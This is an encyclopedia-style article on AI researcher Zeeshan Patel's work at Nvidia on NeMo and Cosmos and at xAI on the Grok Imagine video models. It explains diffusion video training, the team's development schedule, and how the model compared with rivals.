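# Zeeshan Patel's departure from xAI's Grok Imagine video team, January 2026

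## xAI, video generation and Patel's work at Nvidia before May 2025

Zeeshan Patel, an AI researcher who came from the chipmaker Nvidia, announced on 30 January 2026 that he had left xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. He was the first hire on its video generation team, which built Grok Imagine, a tool for making images and short videos. He joined in May 2025, according to LatestLY's *Zeeshan Patel Leaves xAI* (2026), so he stayed less than a year.

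### xAI and Grok in spring 2025

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and that November the company released Grok, a chatbot. Grok runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue the text a user gives it. People can use Grok in its own apps or on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Musk also owned X, and xAI acquired it in March 2025. By the time Patel arrived, xAI had also built Colossus, a supercomputer for training its models.

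In Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next* (2026), a podcast interview with the former xAI engineer Ethan He, the host swyx recalls that Grok at first handled only text, or relied on a partnership with the image-model developer Black Forest Labs for images. In 2024 xAI introduced its own text-to-image model, Aurora, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Elon Musk says his xAI company will release a 'great AI-generated game'* (2025). Ethan He, who moved from Nvidia to xAI in mid-2025, says the company's video effort started with "no infra, no data, and no model".

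Nvidia, meanwhile, had just published a detailed recipe for training video models, with Patel's and He's names on much of it.

### From Berkeley to Nvidia

Patel's author page on Nvidia's developer site, *Zeeshan Patel*, describes him as a research intern and a master's student in electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, where he had already earned a bachelor's degree in computer science. When he left xAI, the press called him an engineer, as in the headline of Storyboard18's *Ex-Nvidia engineer exits Elon Musk's xAI nine months after building Grok Imagine* (2026).

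The page has no dates, and Patel's publications give only a rough idea of how long he worked at Nvidia. A theory paper from December 2024 lists Berkeley as his only affiliation. He and Ethan He are both named on a post on Nvidia's developer blog, which Nvidia's release notes for the software it covers date to 7 January 2025. The main paper on that software followed in March. Patel may have gone from intern to employee during his time there, but his author page doesn't show it. His colleague was more senior; Nvidia's *Ethan He* gives He's position as senior deep learning algorithm engineer.

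Nvidia's big video project in those months was Cosmos. He describes it on the podcast as a giant video model that aims to simulate the world and give robotics researchers a base to build on. The work took about a year, by his account, and Nvidia released the first version in January 2025 with the paper *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025). "Physical AI" is the company's term for AI that runs robots, cars and other machines. The paper's acknowledgments include 1X Technologies, which makes humanoid robots, for the robot data used in one experiment. Patel's profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, lists the Cosmos paper as one of his four. Nvidia continued the project after both men had left, and *Cosmos 3* (2026) came with downloadable models and five sets of synthetic training data, on subjects including driving and warehouse work.

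Nvidia's *Training Video Foundation Models with NVIDIA NeMo* (2025) gives the clearest account of Patel's own work at the company. The paper explains how to use NeMo, Nvidia's open-source software for training large models, for video models, including Cosmos, and ends with a list of each contributor's work.

### How a video generation model learns

Most raw video can't be used for training as it is. Films and phone recordings jump from shot to shot, and a model trained on them would learn the jumps too. NeMo's first program therefore cuts the video wherever the colors change sharply between frames. This makes too many cuts, so a second check compares neighboring clips and rejoins those with similar enough content. The result is a collection of short, continuous shots.

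Each shot then needs a description, because the finished model has to connect words with moving pictures. Titles from the internet are little help, and He gives the example of a video of mountains titled "I'm so happy today". Instead, another AI model that takes in pictures and produces text writes the captions, and Nvidia advises users to check them by hand. For Cosmos, He says, the captioning model was trained on descriptions by human labelers, who wrote in enough detail that a blind person could reconstruct the scene from the text.

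Captioning is also the slow step, because the captioning model can have several billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while the model that indexes clips for search has a few hundred million. With one copy of each, the smaller model would be idle most of the time. NeMo runs more copies of the slower stages so that every stage processes video at the same rate. In the January blog post, Nvidia reported that a thousand GPUs (the chips that do nearly all AI training) processed 20 million hours of video 89 times as fast as unoptimized software on ordinary processors drawing the same power.

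The next step is compression. A frame of a thousand by a thousand pixels has a million pixels, too many for a transformer, the network design behind language models, to process separately. A video tokenizer is a network that turns video into a much smaller set of numbers and can turn those numbers back into pixels. If it shrinks height, width and duration by a factor of eight each, a block of 512 pixels becomes one position, which holds a short list of numbers, usually sixteen or forty-eight according to He. With three color values per pixel and sixteen numbers per position, 1,536 numbers become 16, a 96-fold reduction. This is close to the NeMo paper's claim that a tokenizer can shrink a dataset more than a hundredfold. The software then groups neighboring positions into tokens, the units that the transformer processes.

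In the paper, about a billion images and a hundred million videos take up roughly 100 terabytes even after compression. Few computing clusters can store that much, so the data stay in cloud storage and the GPUs fetch them during training. Several GPUs often need the same data, and the network gets congested if each downloads its own copy. In NeMo, each GPU downloads a different piece and passes it on to the others.

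That dataset includes images because developers train an image model first and build the video model on top of it, as he explains on the podcast. This type of model learns language only from captions, and a billion captioned images take far less computing power to process than a billion captioned videos. NeMo can also train on images and videos in the same run. It packs images and clips of different lengths end to end into a single sequence, whereas older methods padded the shorter ones with blanks.

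Then the learning proper begins. Nvidia's pipeline trains a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. The program takes a compressed clip $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$ at random, and mixes the clip with random static $\epsilon_t$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the clip survives and $\sigma_t$ how much static goes in. At a low $t$ the mixture $z_t$ is almost the original clip, and at the highest it is almost pure noise. The network receives $z_t$ and has to work out which noise the program added. Its score is the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

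$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,\epsilon_t}\big[\, w(t)\, \lVert \epsilon_t - \epsilon_\theta(z_t; t, y) \rVert^2 \,\big]$$

The term $\epsilon_\theta(z_t; t, y)$ is the network's estimate of the noise, given the mixture $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and the caption $y$ in numerical form; $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters. The double bars with the small 2 stand for the sum of the squared differences between the true noise and the estimate. The weight $w(t)$ makes errors count more at some noise levels than at others. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many random draws, with $t$ drawn evenly from 1 to $T$ and each number in the noise drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. This is the textbook form, but in practice NeMo takes its weights and its spread of noise levels from EDM, a recipe that Tero Karras and colleagues published in 2022.

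Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clip, since the first equation can be solved for $x_0$ given $z_t$ and the noise. When the noise is heavy, many different clips could have produced $z_t$, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is a blurry average of them. This is why generation takes many steps. The model starts from pure noise and removes a little, which narrows the range of possible clips, then predicts again and repeats the process. After the last step, the tokenizer turns the denoised tokens back into pixels.

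The network that makes the predictions is a diffusion transformer. Like any transformer, it uses attention, which lets every token draw information from every other token. The caption enters through a further attention step in each layer, and the noise level enters through adjustments to the scale of the numbers in every layer. In a model of 7 billion parameters, those adjustments alone would take up 2.7 billion. Nvidia replaced them with a version from earlier research that has fewer parameters, which sped up training by as much as 1.2 times.

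### Why one GPU is not enough

A few seconds of high-resolution video can come to tens of thousands of tokens. Nvidia's tests used sequences of 8,192 and 73,728 tokens. Attention links every token with every other, so the longer sequence, with nine times as many tokens, has 81 times as many pairs. During training, the GPU must also keep each layer's intermediate results until it has calculated how to adjust that layer, and for long videos these results take up a lot of memory. NeMo therefore has four main ways to split the work among many GPUs.

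| Method | What each GPU holds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer's parameters | Frequent traffic between GPUs; thin slices waste computing power |
| Fully sharded data parallelism | A share of all parameters, plus the data needed to update them | Needs fast links, since GPUs keep fetching each other's shares |
| Context parallelism | A stretch of the video's token sequence | Traffic during attention, which shows when sequences are short |
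| Pipeline parallelism | A block of consecutive layers | GPUs stand idle at the start and end of each batch |

Context parallelism is the most important kind of parallelism for long videos. Most of a transformer's operations process each token separately, so they work the same way when the tokens are on different GPUs. Attention needs data from other tokens, so NeMo arranges the GPUs in a ring, and each passes its part of the attention data to its neighbor while it calculates with the part it already has. If the sequence is long enough, the calculation takes longer than the transfer, so the transfer adds almost no time.

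No single method was best in every case. The paper recommends fully sharded data parallelism alone for small models and short clips. It recommends adding context parallelism as videos get longer. As models grow, it recommends adding tensor parallelism among the eight GPUs of one machine, then pipeline parallelism across machines.

Some video models reduce computation by restricting attention in some layers. Tokens may attend only to others in the same frame in one layer, only to the same position in other frames in the next, and to all tokens in a third. Splitting the token sequence across GPUs, known as context parallelism, suits full attention but is wasteful for the restricted kinds, which already divide into many small independent problems. The NeMo paper proposes splitting the sequence only for full attention, distributing whole frames or positions for the restricted kinds, and rearranging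 the data in between. At about 74,000 tokens, this hybrid trained a 7-billion-parameter model 2.4 times as fast as context parallelism throughout. At 35,000 tokens, the gain was only 7 to 23 percent, depending on the setup.

The main results are for the standard diffusion transformer, at 7 and 28 billion parameters. Nvidia ran most of these tests on 64 of its H100 GPUs and the heaviest on 256. In the best case, the model's own arithmetic used 48.2 percent of the chips' theoretical computing power, compared with the little over 40 percent reported in the January blog post. The rest is lost to things like waiting for data, and no real training run gets near 100 percent.

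Nvidia compared NeMo with Fast-DiT, Chuanyang Jin and Saining Xie's open-source program for training diffusion transformers. NeMo trained the 7-billion-parameter model up to 1.85 times as fast. Nvidia had first added two of its own efficiency measures to Fast-DiT, the slimmer noise-level adjustments and fully sharded data parallelism, which made the comparison fairer. The 1.85 figure is still a best case, and Nvidia measured it on its own chips. Fast-DiT ran out of memory on the 28-billion-parameter model, so no speed comparison was possible at that size.

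A third test kept the job the same and increased the number of machines from 8 to 32, each with eight GPUs. Ideally, this would make the job run four times as fast. All four workloads reached at least 95 percent of that ideal, or 3.8 times the speed, and most reached 98 percent. Generation was harder to split across GPUs. With the 7-billion-parameter Cosmos model, efficiency was 80 to 90 percent on up to 32 GPUs, though Nvidia got closer to the ideal when the GPUs exchanged data and computed at the same time.

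These measurements all concern speed, not how good the videos look. Speed still affects quality, because a team that trains faster can try more things. He says on the podcast that the number of experiments a team can run per day matters more than anything else.

### What Patel contributed

The list at the end of the NeMo paper names Patel as a core contributor under five headings:

- data loading, with He
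- the diffusion training pipeline, with He, Parth Mannan and Jack Chang
- the performance study, with Mannan, Yan Bai and He
- the design of the hybrid splitting method, with He and Xiaowei Ren
- the study of generation speed, with Tommy Huang and He

Patel is listed first for the training pipeline and the hybrid design, although the paper doesn't say whether the order means anything. Others cut and captioned the clips. Linnan Wang and He contributed the tools for training tokenizers, and two more colleagues wrote and tested the code for the hybrid method.

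Patel and He are both listed under all five headings, so the paper doesn't show which of them did what. It does show that the two, who both went to xAI, had worked on most of what a new video team has to build, from feeding in data to generating video. That was a wide range of work for Patel, a research intern.

Patel's university research points the same way. The largest piece is *Scaling Properties of Diffusion Models for Perceptual Tasks* (2024), by Rahul Ravishankar, Patel, Jathushan Rajasegaran and Jitendra Malik, all at Berkeley. Ravishankar and Patel are equal first authors. The 2025 version, in the proceedings of the computer vision conference CVPR, lists the same four people. The paper uses diffusion models to understand pictures. For example, to estimate how far away each point in a photograph is, the network gets the photograph and a noisy version of the correct distance map, and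 learns to clean up the map. The same method works for tracking motion between two frames and for outlining partly hidden objects.

To measure how accuracy improves with more computing power, the team trained six diffusion transformers, from 15 million to 1.9 billion parameters, on a standard collection of labeled images. The loss fell as computing power $C$ rose, along the curve $L = 0.23 \times C^{-0.0098}$. Ten times the computing power therefore lowers the loss by only about 2 percent. Accuracy on the distance task, after further training, also improved along a regular curve. So did the results when a finished model took more denoising steps, up to a hundred, or when the team combined its answers from up to twenty different noise patterns. A regular curve, even a shallow one, lets a team predict how a larger model will perform before training it. The NeMo paper cites this work as one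 reason for building on diffusion transformers. Ravishankar also joined xAI, where he works on pretraining and multimodal models, according to his home page.

The December 2024 theory paper, *Exploring Diffusion and Flow Matching Under Generator Matching* (Patel, DeLoye and Mathias, 2024), is shorter and has no experiments. It compares diffusion with flow matching, a closely related method. Flow matching mixes clip and noise along a straight line, $z_t = t\epsilon + (1-t)x$, and the network learns the direction from clip to noise, $\epsilon - x$. Patel, DeLoye and Mathias argue that this makes flow matching more robust. Diffusion blurs distinct starting points together, much as heat spreads through metal, and a small error in the estimate can grow into a large one when the process is reversed. Flow matching only moves points along paths, which are easier to retrace.

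The argument is weaker than it looks, because the same paper shows that the two methods coincide when the noise is Gaussian and the mixing schedule matches. It also describes a common way of sampling from diffusion models that adds no randomness after the start and therefore retraces paths too. The supposed fragility would then apply only to one way of running a diffusion model. Still, the paper shows that Patel knew the mathematics of these models as well as the engineering.

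### The report about world models

News of the move to xAI first appeared in October 2025, in a Financial Times article by Cristina Criddle, *Elon Musk's xAI joins race to build 'world models' to power video games*. The article reported that xAI had hired specialists from Nvidia "over the summer" to work on world models, and named Patel and He. It attributed the plan to use such models in games to two unnamed people familiar with the matter, one of whom also mentioned robots. xAI, Patel and He did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

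Other outlets repeated the Financial Times story with credit. TipRanks carried a summary that names Criddle, and PC Gamer cited the two unnamed sources. The Financial Times had written that the two men had experience with world models, and separately that Nvidia was a leader in the field with Omniverse, its simulation platform. The Week (2025) merged these points, writing that the men had experience developing world models for Omniverse. Their published work is on NeMo and Cosmos. The coverage therefore all comes from one report, and the "summer" date in that report does not quite match the May date for Patel.

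People in the field use "world model" loosely, so whether it was the right description of Cosmos depends on the definition. Fortune (2026) defines world models as systems that learn from millions of hours of video to simulate how the physical world behaves. Cosmos fits that definition, and Nvidia sells it as a world model. The Financial Times distinguished video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which predict patterns from their training data, from world models, which would understand cause and effect and respond in real time. By that standard, the first Cosmos diffusion models look more like video generators, since they remove noise from a whole clip at once and the user can't intervene. Patel uses a similar standard on the podcast, saying that a world model has to be interactive, run in real time and keep going for long stretches. Nvidia was still working toward that in November 2026, when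 it published *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026).

xAI's first task was to build an ordinary video generator, though the Financial Times's sources may well have been right about where the company wanted to go. Patel wrote in his post that he had joined as the first hire for a "new video generation team". According to He, xAI was about to build video models when he arrived, and he led a small group on a world model only toward the end of his time there. The Financial Times article also mentions that xAI was advertising for staff in image and video generation, at salaries of $180,000 to $440,000. Cosmos had convinced He that video models improve with scale much as language models do, and he wanted to build one at xAI with more computing power than he had at Nvidia.

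## Building the first video model, May to October 2025

Patel wrote in the post that LatestLY reproduces that the goal when he joined xAI was to "create a SOTA video generation model within ~3 months from scratch". SOTA, or "state of the art", means as good as the best existing system. The team's first model under that plan was Grok Imagine 0.9, which xAI released on 7 October 2025, about five months after Patel started.

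Ethan He gave the fullest account of the work on the Latent Space podcast in June 2026. He said a few engineers built 0.9 in three months. When the hosts asked how the team had done it, he replied that he couldn't comment on xAI specifically, that the process was "quite standard", and that he would take his examples from Cosmos, his earlier project at Nvidia. So his remarks on the team, its tools, its schedule and the sound in 0.9 concern xAI, while most of the technical detail and all of the numbers concern video models in general.

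### What xAI already had

The team had existing xAI systems to build on, despite He's remark that it had no infrastructure, data or model. A few minutes later in the same interview, he credits xAI with "very strong foundations" for processing data and running models, and agrees with the host, swyx, that someone had already set things up so that the team could work fast. The two statements are consistent if the missing infrastructure was software specifically for training video models.

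A company meeting in February 2026 supports that reading. In the transcript that CEO Interviews published as *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026), a presenter from the Imagine team says xAI had no diffusion code six months earlier. xAI had an image model, Aurora, but it generated images token by token, much as a language model writes text, so its training code would have been of limited use. The presenter's remark is also the clearest public sign that Grok Imagine uses diffusion. When swyx asked about the design of xAI's image model, He declined to answer.

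xAI also owned a working video generator. Two months before Patel joined, it bought Hotshot, a startup whose model could make 10-second clips at 1280 by 720 pixels, according to SiliconANGLE's *XAI acquires AI video generation startup Hotshot* (2025). It is unclear what xAI did with that model. But the purchase presumably brought in people who had built a video model before, which makes "from scratch" a little generous, and it raises the question of what exactly was new about the "new video generation team" that Patel joined as first hire.

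Patel lists the quality of the people first among the reasons for the team's speed. Everyone worked toward one goal, with perhaps one short meeting a day. He also had experience from Cosmos, and says he roughly knew what to do the second time.

### What set the schedule

When Vibhu, the podcast's other host, asked whether the three months had started as a deadline from above or the team had worked it out, He answered that it came from "first principle thinking", one of xAI's mottos. The team asked how fast it could acquire videos, how long one round of training would take, how much time extra GPUs would save, and how long human labelers would need to deliver their work. Together, the answers gave the minimum number of days the job could take. At first, He didn't believe the team could reach the goal.

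He gives no figures for any of these steps, but in the standard process some have to wait for others. Human labelers have to write descriptions of clips before the captioning model can be trained. The video model needs the captions, a tokenizer and a finished image model to build on. The faster public version needs the finished video model. Other work can go on in parallel, such as downloading videos or testing code on a small model. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time for the whole project, and more GPUs shorten only the computing steps, not the human labeling.

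A schedule like this has no room for mistakes unless the team can correct them quickly, a point He makes several times. An iteration, in his usage, means getting new data or changing the algorithm, training a model (often a small one), and checking whether it beats the last one. Strong infrastructure and plenty of computing power allow more iterations, which give the team more room for error.

While the team was building 0.9 in mid-2025, staff time was often the bottleneck. Writing a new algorithm or preparing a new set of synthetic data could take a few weeks, during which the GPUs might have no experiments to run. AI coding tools weren't yet good enough to help much. Patel found them extremely good by December 2025, though he also remembers one producing thousands of lines of tangled code that neither he nor the model could fix. By the time of the interview, the same work took a few hours,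 so computing power was becoming the bottleneck again.

### Small bugs

Many of the improvements came from a source that He calls "kind of boring". Fixing small bugs in the data and training pipelines gave the biggest boost to quality, more than new algorithms did. This is a general observation, but He makes it while explaining how xAI worked.

Vibhu found this odd, because a large team ought to find more bugs than a small one. The conversation moved on before He answered, but his point about iterations suggests a reply. Bugs in ordinary software tend to crash the program or produce an obviously wrong result, but a neural network will usually train on faulty data without an obvious error. If a program attaches some captions to the wrong clips, or shifts the sound by a fraction of a second, the loss still falls and the model still makes videos, only worse ones. More people reading the code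 would help, but to find out whether a suspected bug matters, someone has to fix it, retrain the model and compare the results, which takes computing power more than staff.

### Storage, tokens and why images come first

Video models cost about as much to train as medium-sized language models, by He's estimate, and storage accounts for a surprising share. His example is a collection of a billion videos of 5 megabytes each:

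$$10^9 \times 5\ \text{MB} = 5 \times 10^9\ \text{MB} = 5\ \text{PB}$$

A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes. Developers also store the tokenizer's compressed version of every video so they don't have to recompute it for each training run. He says these copies take up about as much space as the videos, which makes 10 petabytes, and he puts the total at "tens of petabytes".

A tokenizer can shrink video a hundredfold relative to raw pixels, but an ordinary video file is already compressed, so the tokenizer's copies are as big as the original files. A five-second clip at 1280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames per second has 120 frames, or about 330 megabytes of raw pixels. A tokenizer that shrinks height, width and duration each by a factor of eight leaves 160 × 90 × 15 = 216,000 positions. With sixteen numbers per position and two bytes per number, that is 6.9 megabytes, slightly more than the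 5 megabytes He assumes for the video file.

People have tried training models directly on video files, He says, but it is extremely hard for models to learn from the MP4 format. A tokenizer produces a smoother code that a network can learn from.

During the interview, swyx looked up Amazon's cloud prices and found that five petabytes would cost about $100,000 a month to store and $230,000 to download once. Swyx estimated the total bill at a few million dollars a month, before any GPUs. For 10 petabytes, storage would cost $200,000 a month and each full download $460,000, so even a $2 million bill would mean downloading everything about four times a month. A team that keeps starting new training runs could do that, since each run has to fetch the data. xAI has its own data centers, so these prices don't show what it paid. When swyx suggested that owning the storage would be cheaper, He agreed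 but added that people who build GPU data centers may not plan for that much of it.

The number of tokens is the other constraint. In Cosmos, five seconds of video came to 50,000 or 60,000 tokens. The clip above has 216,000 positions, which make 54,000 tokens if each token covers a two-by-two block. At the Cosmos rate, a six-second clip, the length of Grok Imagine's first videos, would be 60,000 to 72,000 tokens, and fifty seconds would be 500,000 to 600,000. Going from five seconds to fifty increases the number of token pairs for attention a hundredfold, from about 3 billion to about 300 billion.

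Compressing the video in time keeps these numbers down. He mentions a tokenizer that shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and duration by a factor of four. Without the compression in time, the sequence would be four times as long. The compression also adds a delay, because the model produces frames in groups and can't react to the user in the middle of a group. The delay hardly matters for a short clip made from a prompt, but it does matter for the interactive world models He wanted to build later.

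Developers can fit far more captioned examples into a given number of tokens by training an image model first. Under the same assumptions, a 1280 by 720 pixel image is 3,600 tokens, a fifteenth of the five-second clip. The tokens in a billion captioned images would therefore cover only about 67 million captioned clips. A model trained on, say, ten million videos might not have had enough language in its training data to learn to interpret people's requests, according to He. Developers leave a small share of the training material without captions, which he says helps the model generalize.

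A billion five-second clips would be 50 to 60 trillion tokens, which is consistent with He's figure of "tens of trillions" of visual tokens for Cosmos. As an example of network size, he cites LTX, an open model with 19 billion parameters. He gives no equivalent figures for Grok Imagine.

### The cost of detailed captions

A video model trained on very detailed captions takes short requests literally. If a user types "a cat", He explains, the model may show a motionless cat against a white background, because the request mentions neither movement nor a background. Developers therefore use a language model to expand the request into the kind of description the video model was trained on. Cosmos used an existing open language model for this, larger than the 7-billion-parameter video model it was paired with. He remembers asking Cosmos for a happy sheep, which looked like crude computer graphics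 without the rewriting and "so beautiful" with it, though the video model was the same. It isn't known how xAI handled short requests in 0.9, but it could have used its own language model, Grok.

### Matching sound to video

Grok Imagine 0.9 generates sound and picture together, and He discusses this part of the model more openly than the rest. He says the hard part was alignment. A caption matches its video only loosely, and can describe a door slamming without giving the second at which it happens. The sound has to come at the right moment, so the model has to learn some sense of time, which text captions don't teach.

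Captioning sound was a separate problem. Most AI models that describe videos can't process audio, and most language models are poor at recognizing the beat, tone and other details of music, even when they can guess the song. He wants captions for sound to be as detailed as those for Cosmos, so that a deaf person could understand what the music is like. Reaching that level of detail took a lot of work with synthetic data and human labelers.

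In He's view, speech is close to text, with some characteristics of the voice added, and a model can treat it as a series of separate units. Music is continuous and doesn't divide that way. When the hosts objected that speech has tone and hesitation too, He qualified his claim with "largely".

He believes 0.9 was the first model to generate video and sound together at a large scale, though that depends on what counts as large. Google's Veo 3 had offered video with sound since May 2025, and OpenAI's Sora 2, which also produces both, came out a week before 0.9.

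### Making generation fast

A trained diffusion model is slow because every denoising step runs the whole network. Patel says flow matching usually takes about 100 steps, and older diffusion models up to 1,000. The biggest gain in speed comes from step distillation, which trains a second model to reach in perhaps ten steps the result that the first reaches in a hundred. Models released for public use usually run in only a few steps. Cosmos had four-step and eight-step versions, and a single step was enough for simpler jobs, such as turning one kind of image into another. Going from 100 steps to four cuts the computation needed for denoising by a factor of 25.

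Skipping steps normally gives a blurry average, so it isn't obvious why this should work. According to He, the second model has an easier task because it only has to imitate one model of fixed size, while the first had to learn from the full variety of internet video. If the first model adds no randomness along the way, each pattern of starting noise leads to one particular clip, so the second model has a single answer to learn instead of several to average.

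Developers often add an older technique, the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network scores how real an image looks and the generator is trained to score well. The generator doesn't have to reproduce a particular image from the internet, but a blurry average would score poorly. He says people typically combine several such methods.

He is less direct about xAI's own model. When the hosts remarked on how fast Grok generated images, swyx attributed the speed to distillation and efficient software for running the model. He replied that there were "a bunch of things", mentioned distillation again and praised the team responsible for that software. He also pointed out that some rival systems spend minutes thinking before they produce an image.

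### Grok Imagine before version 0.9

xAI first gave a public date on 9 July 2025, in the livestream that introduced its language model Grok 4. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported the schedule: a coding model in August, a multimodal agent in September and a video model in October. At the end of the broadcast, transcribed in Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!*, a speaker added that xAI expected to start training a video model within three or four weeks, on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. That would put the start between 30 July and 6 August. Whether the training began on time, or used that many chips, is unknown.

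Grok users got a video tool well before October, however. On 28 July Musk posted a six-second sample with the words "Working out the bugs" (Social Media Today, 2025), and the Grok app invited people to join a waitlist. Subscribers paying $30 or $35 a month then got access to Grok Imagine, which made looping clips of about six seconds with matching sound, according to TechRadar's *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode*. According to ETCentric's *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, ‘Spicy’ Mode* (2025), published on 8 August, the tool started from a still image that the user uploaded or had Grok generate, and added background music and ambient sound. xAI later called this version 0.1.

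It is unclear which model powered Imagine's video generation. On 29 July, the Grok account on X announced that video generation was coming through Imagine, "powered by Aurora", in a post that Dataconomy (2025) reproduced. The chatbot uses that account to answer users, so a person at xAI may not have written the post. The post also promised early access in October, but subscribers had the tool by early August. ETCentric wrote that xAI had retired Aurora in May and that Imagine replaced it.

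Even if the post is right, Aurora could have made the still pictures, but as an image model it would not by itself explain the motion or the sound. Something else probably animated the images, perhaps Hotshot's technology or an early model from Patel's team. The latter is hard to reconcile with the Imagine presenter's memory of having no diffusion code that August. Both He and the press accounts of Patel's post treat 0.9 as the team's first release.

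### When the three months began

Whether the team kept to three months depends on the day one starts counting.

| Possible start | Date | Time until 7 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel joins, according to LatestLY | May 2025 | About five months |
| Livestream promises a video model for October | 9 July | 90 days |
| Planned start of training | 30 July to 6 August | Nine to ten weeks |
| "Six months ago" at the February 2026 meeting | August | About two months |

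His figure of three months fits best if it starts with his own arrival, which he dates to mid-2025, about when xAI was going to start building video models. Early July to 7 October is almost exactly three months. xAI had also settled on October by 9 July at the latest.

Patel had his three-month goal from the time he joined. If the three months started in May, the deadline was August, and version 0.9 missed it by about two months. Only version 0.1 came out in time, and the outlets don't report him mentioning that version or claiming that the team met the deadline. Storyboard18 paraphrases him as saying that 0.9 came "after several months of development". The three months may have started only once there was a team, since Patel was the first hire and may have spent his first weeks recruiting and planning.

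The August date from the company meeting is the least reliable. The presenters wanted to show how far Imagine had come, so they had a reason to date the start late, and "six months" is a round number. Musk, more careful at the same meeting, said that six months earlier xAI had "basically nothing or were very weak" in image and video. "Very weak" is more accurate, since Grok Imagine was already making clips with sound that August.

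Three months is a fair figure for the main stretch of work, in which a small team went from having no video model to releasing one publicly. It excludes Patel's first weeks and possibly the work on 0.1. Even five months would be quick compared with the year Cosmos took, though xAI's team could draw on what was learned in that year.

### What 0.9 could do

Musk announced Grok Imagine 0.9 a day or two before xAI did. The Hans India's *Grok Imagine 0.9 Launched by Elon Musk* dates his announcement to 5 October, while the post that Influencer Marketing Hub (2025) reproduces is dated 6 October. xAI followed on 7 October with posts that the Korean site Startup Recipe (2025) collected. It called 0.9 its "new video generation model", claimed "massive upgrades from v0.1 in visual quality, motion, audio generation, and more", and made the model free in all its products. In a second post, xAI showed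 a dragon with matching sound and promised cinematic results with "no editing required".

In the examples, characters could speak or sing with matching lip movements, whereas the August version had offered music and background noise. Fast movement was more coherent, and the model could shift focus from one part of a scene to another. AIBars' *xAI Launches Imagine v0.9 Video Generation Model* (2025) describes a ski jump without distortion from takeoff to landing, and cites Musk's statement that a video took less than 15 seconds to make. It gives one to two minutes for Sora 2, without a source. Sora 2 was also invitation-only.

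AIBars also reports that the model misread prompts, didn't always match sound to picture, and couldn't handle Chinese. The site doesn't describe how anyone tested this, but mismatched sound is the problem that He singles out as the hard one.

Patel had aimed for a state-of-the-art model, and the launch did little to show that 0.9 was one. xAI's posts compared it with 0.1, which was easy to beat. By Musk's figure, 0.9 was faster than Sora 2, if the one to two minutes is right. Free access was another advantage, but neither speed nor free access shows how good the videos look. The leaderboard results that xAI's staff cited at the February meeting were for version 1.0.

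## Grok Imagine in use, October 2025 to January 2026

### Version 1.0

xAI released the successor to 0.9 in two stages, and Patel's post fell between them. On 28 January 2026 the company opened the model to developers through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model for a fee. The announcement, xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026), described "our most powerful video-audio generative model yet" but gave no version number. Patel announced his departure on 30 January. The name Grok Imagine 1.0 followed on 2 February, in a post on X that TechSpot (2026) reproduced.

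LatestLY already called 1.0 the current version on 30 January, so the name was probably in use before the launch. According to Storyboard18, Musk shared xAI's announcement and wrote that 1.0 was "now in wide release". His wording also suggests that some people had it earlier.

For ordinary users, the main change was ten-second clips at 1280 by 720 pixels (720p), up from about six seconds when Imagine launched. Developers could request up to 15 seconds, at 720p or 854 by 480, according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI. xAI disclosed nothing about how it built 1.0, but if the model uses full attention, it has to process about 2.8 times as many pairs of tokens for a ten-second clip as for a six-second one.

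xAI promised "dramatically better audio", and clips could include dialogue, sound effects and music. Users could also edit an existing video by typing a request, for example to swap an object or turn a summer scene into winter. To get past the ten-second limit, people joined clips together. Dogan Ural, xAI's creative ambassador, made a 50-second film this way, in which an android plays the cello to a large audience.

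Developers paid $4.20 per minute of Grok Imagine video, or 70 cents for a ten-second clip. Google charged $12 a minute for Veo 3.1 and OpenAI $30 for Sora 2 Pro, both with sound. The Chinese model Kling 2.5 Turbo cost the same as Grok Imagine but made silent video. Grok Imagine's 480p video was probably cheaper than its 720p video. The reseller Pika's price list, *Grok Imagine Video*, shows 5.3 cents a second for 480p and 7.4 cents for 720p, which would fit xAI prices of 5 and 7 cents plus a markup of about 5 percent.

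### Was it state of the art?

Two independent websites ranked the new model around the time of its launch. Both use blind comparisons, in which a visitor watches two videos that different models made from the same prompt and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that is $d$ points ahead of another should win this share of their matches:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

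A lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of the time, and a lead of 10 points only 51 percent.

On the first site, Artificial Analysis, Grok Imagine 1.0 came top for making videos both from text and from an image. (Ng has a personal investment in Artificial Analysis, as his company's article discloses.) In the text category, xAI's page lists Google's Veo 3.1 Fast fourth and Sora 2 Pro ninth.

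Scores were much closer on the second site, which xAI calls LMArena. On 27 January, Arena (2026) ranked an xAI model fourth for text-to-video with 1,357 points, 13 behind the leading models from Google and OpenAI. At that gap, it would win about 48 percent of its matches against them. The margin of error on xAI's score was 12 points, and Arena put the model's true rank anywhere from first to seventh. Grok Imagine did better on the site's image-to-video list, where it led Veo 3.1 by 5 points.

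The only video-editing results are xAI's own. Human raters comparing edited videos side by side preferred Grok Imagine to Runway's Aleph 64.1 percent of the time and to Kling o1 57 percent of the time. Its advantage was smaller in following instructions, where it beat Kling 53.1 to 46.9 percent. xAI chose the test and the competing models, and doesn't state on its page how many raters took part.

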